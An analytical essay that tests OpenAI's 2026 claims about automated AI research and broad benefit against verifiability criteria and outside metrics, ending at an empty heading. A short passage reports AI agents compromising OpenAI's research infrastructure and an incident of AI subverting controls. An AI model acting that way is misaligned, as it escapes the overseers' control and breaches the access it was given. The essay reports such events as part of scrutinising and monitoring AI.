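# Checking AI companies' published claims about automated research and broad benefit

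## What AI companies promise, and when a promise can be checked

The companies that build the most capable AI systems often claim in their published plans, forecasts and mission statements that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, and that people in general will share the gains. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made both claims on 8 June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*, a short plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026) give the company three main goals, which are to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while "working to ensure the gains are widely shared", and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. In much of the rest, they compare AI with the electrification of rural America, argue against automating everything, and call for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown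 if necessary.

OpenAI first published the plan as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", the title given in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*. It is easy to confuse with *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), an announcement from the previous October about OpenAI's corporate structure, which Taylor wrote as chair of the company's board.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of what people do with their minds. There is no settled definition, and OpenAI alone has used at least two. Its Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, uses "generally smarter than humans". An economist could try to apply the Charter's definition one occupation at a time, but applying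 the other would first require a theory of intelligence. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when someone asked Altman in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a date for an automated AI researcher. The June plan uses the term several times but never defines it.

In automated AI research, AI systems develop better AI by choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the phrase more loosely for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. In that sense, the leading companies had already automated some of their research by the time of the workshop. Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems building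 more capable successors that then do the same. In the "full" version, no human takes part. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine surpassed its makers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that Anthropic had not reached that point and that it was not inevitable.

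Toner and colleagues give two reasons why these claims matter to the public. As AI takes over more of the research, people inside the companies understand and control less of it. If the research also speeds up, everyone outside has less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. The claims about sharing matter more directly, because they concern who will be able to use these systems and who will be paid.

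Investors also had a reason to read the plan closely. It appeared the same day as the news that OpenAI had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported for CNN that the company was last valued at $852 billion, after it raised $122 billion in March. By 2028 OpenAI expects to spend about as much as it raised in March on computing power for AI research alone, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. Anyone who buys the shares is betting partly on what that research will produce. But a confidential filing keeps financial statements and risk disclosures out of public view, so in June prospective buyers could read the plan but not the accounts. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* inferred from the timing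 that the plan might be public relations.

Five days before the plan, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that asks the US Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, and to have it prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Regulators would need some measure of that progress. Toner and colleagues found that evidence about automation inside the companies currently comes almost entirely from what the companies choose to release. Even published metrics may not lead to action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported metrics on AI's role in its research without proposing a level at which any of them would trigger limits.

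### Four kinds of statement

Company plans mix reports of fact, forecasts, commitments and aspirations, often within a sentence, and different evidence counts against each.

A report of fact is about the present or the past, so it can be checked against records. For example, Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026 can be checked against the company's code history. Outsiders usually have trouble checking such reports because the company holds the records. OpenAI's June plan contains very few reports of fact. Its only statistics are about the twentieth century, when, according to Altman and Pachocki, average lifespan rose by about 23 years and average real income by about half.

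A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it fails if the date arrives without the event. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* makes a fairly plain forecast that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026, and probably of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. "Very small" is vague, but one accepted finding would be enough to confirm the 2026 forecast. "More significant" is harder to check.

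Forecasters can also attach a probability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. If no model has done so by then, that alone will not prove Clark wrong, since the forecast left up to a 40% chance that this would happen. The forecast can still be scored. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting skill, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster's average over many forecasts shows whether they know more than that person.

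A commitment concerns the speaker's own conduct. In its policy agenda, OpenAI commits to paying its own way on energy so that its data centres do not raise other people's electricity prices. Utilities, their regulators and their customers can check this without OpenAI's help, at least where a data centre's effect on local prices is large enough to separate from other causes. Companies have some reason to phrase their intentions as forecasts, because a failed forecast is only a mistake and not a breach of a commitment.

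An aspiration states something the speaker wants, such as "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life", from the same agenda. No event would show it to be false. The speaker's conduct can be evidence that they don't really want it, or want something else more, but arguments about sincerity are rarely settled.

### From "verifiable claims" to five questions

For several years, people have asked AI companies to make claims that outsiders can test. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called for "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be falsifiable, which evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true, even if they can't prove them. The several dozen contributors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies. Miles Brundage, the first author, and his co-author Jack Clark worked at OpenAI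 at the time.

Brundage and colleagues began from the observation that the AI industry had produced many ethics principles, that none were binding, and that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following its own. They compared this with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, standards and institutions around it, and would need more than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. Claims about AI development, they wrote, are often too vague to assess from the limited public information. Their sample claims included a promise to follow a data-use protocol that the developer has already specified and a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests. An auditor with access could test the data promise in an afternoon, but nobody could say what would break the promise about society. Their proposed remedies ranged from third-party audits to hardware that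 could help substantiate a company's claims about its use of computing power.

Five questions turn this idea into a test for a single sentence:

1. Is the term defined? People who disagree about what AGI means can look at the same system and disagree about whether it has arrived.
2. Is there a measure? Even with a definition, someone has to be able to say how much is enough.
3. Is there a date? A claim without one can go unfulfilled for a century and still not have failed.
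4. Can outsiders see the evidence? A company may have excellent records that nobody else has read.
5. Does someone other than the company judge? The Decoder, a technology news site, complained that in the case of AGI the companies with the most money at stake decide for themselves whether they have built it, with no public standard and no independent oversight.

A claim can meet some of these criteria but not others. If a company uses its own records to calculate the share of its code written by AI, the claim has a measure and a date, but may still lack public evidence and an independent judge.

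### Four sentences from the plan

The table applies the questions to four statements from the June plan, in shortened form.

| Statement | Term defined? | Measure? | Date? | Evidence outsiders can see? | Outside judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI | No | No | Yes | Little | None named |
| AI doing AI research will become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" | No | No | "Within the next few years" | Some | None named |
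| OpenAI is "working to ensure the gains are widely shared" | No | No | No | Some, on the economy | None named |
| OpenAI aims to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI | Not in the plan | Implied by "everyone" | No | Some, on who uses AI | None named |

The sentence about March 2028 is hard to test, although it looks the most testable of the four because it names a month. Altman and Pachocki wrote only that this "may" happen, so the sentence will be right whether AI is doing nearly all of OpenAI's research in April 2028 or almost none. They also present it as an "internal belief", which makes it a report on what people at OpenAI thought in June 2026. To refute it, an outsider would need evidence of what they thought. Readers tend to miss these qualifications. TechRadar's account of the plan, for example, says OpenAI estimates that AI systems "will" conduct a significant portion of the research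 by that date.

"Significant fraction" is also unclear because it doesn't specify what the fraction is of. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects, and several could supply an answer. A company could measure how its researchers divide their hours, how it divides its computing power among research activities, what share of research spending goes to computing power, or how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. These measures can give different results. If AI wrote nine tenths of a laboratory's code while people still chose every experiment, the fraction would be nine tenths when measured by code and close to zero when measured by choice of experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that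 the metrics work best in combination.

Altman and Pachocki add that the AI systems will work "in tandem with" human researchers, so someone would also have to divide the credit for joint work. Toner and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. They also suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people.

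It would not be hard for OpenAI to write a version of its 2028 target that outsiders could check. For example, it could say that by 31 March 2028 AI systems will design at least half of the experiments it runs, weighted by computing cost, and that an outside auditor will publish the share. So far, the company's wording for the target has varied, and according to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have said that they will "define what that means" when they get there.

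The size of the fraction matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. Speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to scientific work. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, then

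whole speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose half of research time is coding, and coding becomes ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 55, because the 50 hours of coding shrink to 5 and the other 50 hours stay the same. The whole project is about 1.8 times faster. An eightfold gain in coding would have achieved almost as much, and even instant coding would only have doubled the pace. The other work now takes up more than nine tenths of the total, so the next improvement has to come from there.

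In ordinary English, a "significant fraction" of the work could mean a fifth or nine tenths. By the formula, if AI takes over a fifth, research can go at most 1.25 times faster, however good the AI is. If it takes over nine tenths, the limit is ten times faster, so the two readings allow for very different amounts of progress in a year.

Anthropic reported an example of this effect in its own work, where human code review became a new bottleneck once AI let engineers produce much more code. Amdahl's law is a limited guide to research, however, because it assumes that the work stays the same while parts of it speed up. A laboratory may choose projects that need more code once coding becomes easier. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor accepts that a system with superhuman skill at choosing experiments could partly make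 up for the slowness of running them. The contributor still thinks the basic point holds, and gives a case in which activities that AI barely helps make up at least 1% of the workload, so progress cannot be more than a hundred times faster.

This bears on the second statement in the table, that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor of the pace of progress. If Amdahl's law describes AI laboratories well, the slowest remaining step will set the pace, and that step may be human judgment or the supply of chips. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about this. Some expected each bottleneck to give way as progress sped up. Others expected a plateau, or thought people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the dispute, because both camps can explain away evidence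 against their view. Optimists can say that a remaining bottleneck is about to give way, while sceptics can say that each success only brings the next bottleneck closer.

Outsiders can observe part of what the claim describes. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how much less computing power models need each year to reach a given level of performance, and several research groups already estimate this. A large, sustained jump in efficiency would be consistent with the claim, but would not show that automated research caused it. The claim also has no definite deadline, because "the next few years" does not specify an end date.

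"Working to ensure the gains are widely shared" commits OpenAI to effort but not to any particular result. The statement would remain true even if very few people received the gains, as long as someone at the company had been working on the problem. In the next sentence of the plan, OpenAI writes that everyone "should have an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates, but people could have that opportunity without receiving a share.

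It is also unclear what people would be sharing. Altman and Pachocki write in different places about access to AI, prosperity and power, and any of these could spread without the others. Everyone might have a capable assistant on their phone while the profits went to a few shareholders. A government might tax those profits and pay them out to all its citizens, but the citizens would still have no say over how companies build AI. Each version of broad benefit needs its own measure: the number of users for access, incomes for prosperity, and, for power, something closer to a list of who can make or block which decisions. The public evidence on incomes is good, and much better than the evidence on research inside OpenAI, because governments publish it. But readers will not be able to tell from the income figures how much of any change OpenAI caused.

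The last statement contains the plan's most exacting phrase, "everyone on Earth." One person without a personal AGI is enough to show that OpenAI has not reached the goal. But the goal has no date, so a shortfall at any given moment shows only that it is unfinished. Whether OpenAI has reached it also depends on what counts as a personal AGI. Under the Charter's definition, each person would command a system that outperforms humans at most paid work. Under a looser definition, a free chatbot with a good memory might qualify. Nothing in the plan rules out the possibility that OpenAI could announce success under the looser definition long before it came near the stricter one. The goal still says "everyone," but the plan's title no longer does, and "broad benefit" is much easier to deliver.

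### Why a company might prefer vague words

Companies have respectable reasons for writing this way, since a mission has to guide decisions in circumstances that nobody can foresee. OpenAI acknowledges in its Charter that the timeline to AGI is uncertain and offers its principles as a guide throughout its development. In its policy agenda, it lists "adaptability" as a principle, by which it means being ready to change its positions as it learns. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, likewise grants that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". If a company had set a precise target for broad benefit in 2020, such as a number of people with access to a particular product, that target might no longer mean much.

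This is a good argument for a vague mission, but a weaker defence of "may" in a dated forecast, because forecasters can express uncertainty as a probability. Clark is presumably no surer about 2028 than Altman and Pachocki are, but still gave a percentage.

Precise targets also encourage gaming. If a company promised that AI would write 90% of its code by some date, its engineers could meet the target by having AI write a lot of unneeded code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said in the same document that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity over quality. It also said that it does not reward staff for lines written, which is the right precaution. Chan and colleagues find similar weaknesses in test scores. Test questions leak into training data, developers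 may train towards the evaluation, and companies may leave out weak results. They recommend using several metrics that fail in different ways. A laboratory can inflate its code output fairly easily, but it would struggle to do so while also cutting the defect rate and the hours people spend on review.

Some of the evidence is also commercially sensitive. Rivals would benefit from knowing, for example, how a company divides its computing power among research projects. Chan and colleagues accept that some metrics should go only to auditors or to certain government officials. The public then can't see the evidence and has to rely on the independence of the people who can.

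Brundage and colleagues had already conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. "Benefits all of humanity" is surely one of them. They also described how engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries handle such broad claims. The engineers start with the broad claim, for instance that a plant is safe, and break it down into narrower claims, each with its own evidence and an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Regulators often require the resulting document, called an assurance case, before they grant a certificate. An AI company could do the same with its mission, keeping the main statement as broad as it likes and supporting it with narrower claims that have measures and dates. NDTV, reporting on the June plan, said the plan did not contain a detailed roadmap.

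## OpenAI's automated research intern, due and declared in September 2026

OpenAI's first dated target for automated research has fallen due. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In the same broadcast, Pachocki said he expected systems that could do AI research at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information, a technology news site.

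This wording gave each target a date but few other details. An intern's work can range from cleaning data to writing a publishable paper. Neither version specifies which kind of intern OpenAI had in mind, how often the system would have to succeed, or how much help it could have.

In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, gave part of a definition: an "autonomous AI research intern" would handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Comparing the system with actual interns is the most natural way to read "intern-level", although Brown was giving only a personal preference.

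OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. The announcement is in the third paragraph of *Research acceleration* (2026), a post subtitled "The view inside OpenAI". OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

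The task length of a few days was already in Heaven's article, so OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition to fit the result. But the intern was described as "autonomous" in March, and by September it worked under human direction. This change makes the goal easier to reach, because a person who directs the work can also step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI did not say which measurement it used to decide that it had met the goal, or what success rate would have counted as missing it.

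### Four versions of the 2028 target

OpenAI also said in September that it was making "strong progress" towards the second target. The wording of that target has changed more than that of the first.

| When | What OpenAI would have by 2028 | Who reported or wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher", by March | Altman, quoted by Engadget |
| March 2026 | A full multi-agent research system | Heaven |
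| June 2026 | Perhaps "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI, by March | Altman and Pachocki |
| September 2026 | "An automated AI researcher", by March, able to work under human supervision | OpenAI |

The June version is about a share of the work and the other three are about a system, so OpenAI could meet either kind of goal without the other. In March 2028, it might have an automated researcher that can run a project from start to finish but is so expensive that people still do 95% of the research. The system would then not be doing a significant fraction of the work. Or ordinary coding agents might do half of the work at OpenAI while none of them could manage a project.

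The three versions that describe a system also differ in ambition. According to Heaven, Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that keep working indefinitely. A single system that makes progress under supervision is a much less ambitious goal. It may also fall short of a "legitimate" researcher, though many legitimate human researchers have supervisors too.

### What the September figures measure

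OpenAI gives two caveats that apply to most of its data. A "researcher" is any member of its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the figures on coding agents cover most but not all of their use.

The best-known figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The August figure amounts to about 25 hours of running time per human workday, roughly what one agent would log running day and night. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warns that the number may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. An agent that spends the night repeating a failed approach logs as much time as one that finds a serious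 bug.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) also rejected the inference that research at OpenAI had become three times faster, because the figure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. OpenAI did not claim a threefold gain either, and wrote that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep up with these metrics. An outside estimate from earlier in 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from about 1.4 times at the start of the year.

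OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of AI at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. As The Rundown AI pointed out, the figures don't measure what the work costs OpenAI. Rising use is decent evidence that researchers find the agents helpful, since they could stop using them, but it is poor evidence of how helpful the agents are. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the figures, even if researchers worked exactly as before.

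Researchers were also contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. This average leaves out people who ran no experiments, and a quick check counts the same as a long training run. OpenAI noted that the number had risen along with the use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. More computing power would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI did not try to separate the two causes.

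OpenAI found that daily posts had fallen in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as the company knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by humans. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance decline, and one team stopped holding them. These declines are better evidence that agents have replaced some human work than any count of hours, because they reflect researchers no longer needing a colleague's help. But the work replaced is troubleshooting, which is quite different from research.

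The success rates come closest to testing the claim about an intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. However, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a human four to eight hours.

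OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for a clean measurement, but research often ends without a clear success or failure, so the remaining tasks are probably more like engineering than the average research task. The company warned that such metrics are "complex to develop and validate". The sample also contains only the work that researchers chose to hand over. The success rate will rise if they learn what the agents are good at and delegate more of it, even if the agents stay the same, and it may fall if they delegate harder work, even while the agents improve.

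### Does anything test "a few days"?

The longest tasks that OpenAI discusses in the text of its September post would take a person four to eight hours, at most one working day. The phrase "a few days" in the definition suggests about three working days, or 24 hours of work. None of the rates OpenAI describes in the text is for tasks that long, so readers cannot tell from them whether its agents met that part of the definition.

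OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report published on 18 November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So a month after OpenAI declared that it had an automated research intern, its agents still failed about two thirds of the time when working alone on tasks of roughly a day.

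The two October rates allow a rough guess about longer tasks. The success rate fell by roughly a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when task length doubled from about three hours to about six. If each further doubling cut the rate by another quarter, agents working alone would succeed at about 27% of twelve-hour tasks and 20% of 24-hour tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 4% at 24 hours. These numbers are only illustrations, because two points are weak evidence of a trend and longer tasks may well fail for other reasons.

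Even a rate of 20% would not refute OpenAI's claim. The definition allows human direction, and with some help the rate would be higher. It also requires only that the system "can" carry out such tasks, without saying how often. On the most generous reading, a handful of successes at three-day tasks would be enough, and OpenAI very likely had those. A stricter reading is that a researcher can give an intern a three-day task and usually expect a useful result. The published figures don't show whether the system meets that standard, because OpenAI did not report how often agents with human help finish tasks of that length.

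In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used a higher success threshold, 80%, and estimated the longest tasks that agents could complete at that rate. The estimate for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Data from Google gave about nine minutes. Many people would call an assistant unreliable if it could be trusted only with 15-minute tasks, but there is no human success rate for comparison, and human interns also fail, especially in their first weeks in a large, unfamiliar codebase.

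For a better test, OpenAI could choose a set of three-day research tasks in advance, give some to interns and some to agents with the same amount of supervision, and have the results graded by people who don't know which group produced them. This would take some researcher time, but it would show OpenAI whether "intern" was an accurate description.

### Who had the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models had come from. Evidence of this kind was mostly absent in September, and the question is close to the test of first authorship that Toner and colleagues proposed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarizes the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers in pretraining, the first and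 largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

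This is consistent with a capable assistant that has only begun to contribute its own ideas. The evidence is a small number of recollections, and people can misremember who had an idea, particularly when they were working with software rather than a colleague who could correct them. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. One had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

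Success also depended on the type of work. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The overall success rate therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks, and OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the improvement since March.

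Meanwhile, AI use kept rising. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Comparing 5.7 directly with the 3.1 from August understates the growth, because the August figure is per workday of human labour and the October figure is per calendar day, including weekends. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day.

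OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The headcount answer implies an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more a person produces with AI than without it. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, each person with agents produces 100/60, or about 1.7 times as much. That is close to the outside estimate of 1.6 and far below 3.1 and 5.7. The calculation assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, so the implied uplift is smaller if the last people to join a team add less than the first. The question was also hypothetical.

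In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is strong evidence of what those researchers preferred, but neither option was a research intern.

The November report also covers how much the models themselves have improved. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, its leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, had estimated a trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Even if OpenAI's progress has sped up by about a sixth, extra computing power and staff could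 account for it.

Later in November the company also published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, which measures how well a model predicts each next piece of a text it has not seen before. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that it covers only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was plainly more capable, but they improve greatly by GPT-6.2. An outsider can see from this that OpenAI's pretraining has started to advance again, but not how much of the advance came from AI.

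### Two outside yardsticks

OpenAI had outside work to draw on for some of its measurements. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026, lists the tasks that make up AI research. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its entry for computer scientists is too broad to help much here. One of the tasks listed, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

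Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analyzing results, and communicating them. The category for running jobs, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 1, it is occasionally convenient; and at 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a human mostly leads. At 3, AI does large chunks "under close human direction". At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the output, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI called the ratings quite subjective and invited corrections. It acknowledged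 that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and that a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

On this scale, OpenAI's definition of a research intern is around 3 or 4. "Under human direction" sounds like a 3, but a system that can work alone on a task for a few days would be closer to a 4. In September OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories, but not the ratings, to sort the output of its coding agents, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs later grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

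The last finding agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of decisions. A decision to cancel a project may take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment takes thousands of lines, so the chart of tokens might hardly change if agents began making important choices. The ratings would be more useful here. If OpenAI published its own rating for each of the sixty-odd tasks every few months, readers could see which parts of the job had moved from 3 to 4.

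The other yardstick is the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. They recommended that companies, governments and outside groups focus on eleven of these, which had received relatively little attention. The table compares the eleven with OpenAI's September post and notes where the November report added something relevant.

| Metric | Did OpenAI publish it? |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Not in September, though it gave success rates on real work |
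| Randomized trials comparing humans and AI | Not in September |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Not in September; in November, a survey on what staff would trade for agents |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | No figure; a statement that people make them |
| How researchers divide their time | Not in September; in November, growth in weeks spent on safety |
| Reviews of how well oversight caught errors | Not in September |
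| Incidents of AI subverting controls | One incident described, no count |
| Number of researchers | Not in September |
| How computing power is divided | Partly, for one kind of training |
| Share of spending that goes to capital | Not in September |
| List of what AI may do without permission | Not in September |

OpenAI's September data are extensive but include very little of what outside researchers had asked for. Much of the post is about the use of coding agents, which a company can easily measure from its own logs. Chan and colleagues considered the number of researchers, the division of computing power and the capital share of spending relatively straightforward to track, but OpenAI gave none of the three in full. It has a fair excuse for the last two, since Chan and colleagues suggested that companies might report those to governments in confidence.

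Outsiders can learn a lot from even the few numbers in the entry on computing power. In July, agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down part of its training system. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra model, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models. It rose by 17.2% for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models started with about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the total that OpenAI analyzed. The text of the post does not give that share.

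OpenAI instead concluded from the episode that researchers will put computing power to other uses if a safety rule keeps them from using it on one model. That conclusion is relevant to anyone who hopes to slow AI research by restricting the most advanced model.

Chan and colleagues also wanted companies to compare how quickly AI is speeding up safety research and everything else. In November OpenAI reported that the working weeks its staff devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. This figure measures human effort, so it would be good news for safety if agents were helping all areas equally, but less good if they were helping other areas more.

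### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, collected the data and announced the result. Judged by the five questions, the claim had a date from the beginning and a definition by the end, but never a threshold. Outsiders could see summaries of the evidence but not the sessions behind them, and nobody outside the company helped decide whether the goal had been met. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to meet the target it had announced.

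In OpenAI's defence, it published a description of its methods along with the figures, and several of its caveats weaken its own case. A company interested only in publicity could have left out the finding that people had to intervene in most of the successful longer tasks. OpenAI also argued that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, promised to keep reporting even if no law required it, and published the much fuller November report ten weeks later. Fortune (2026) called the September post "unusually granular". Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, criticised the post for using the abbreviation RSI throughout without spelling it out, even though it was meant to inform the public.

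These are good reasons to trust that OpenAI is reporting its data in good faith, but a company can be open about its data and still grade itself generously, so they don't settle the complaint about the verdict. The disclosure did let others disagree with some precision. Naam used OpenAI's own numbers to arrive at 16 minutes, praised the company for setting the standard for transparency, and criticized Anthropic for not releasing data of the same detail and quality.

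## Independent tests of whether AI can do AI research

OpenAI's figures on its research intern all came from inside the company. Without access to OpenAI's logs, outsiders can still give a publicly available model a research task and grade the result.

Most independent tests use tasks that a computer can score. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, and MLE-Bench has 75 data-science competitions. Agents have become very good at such work. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. But researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic scores miss most of this.

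Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. The company Sakana submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the bar for acceptance. But acceptance depends partly on chance. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, 20 submissions will produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

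### Two unpublished papers and six days

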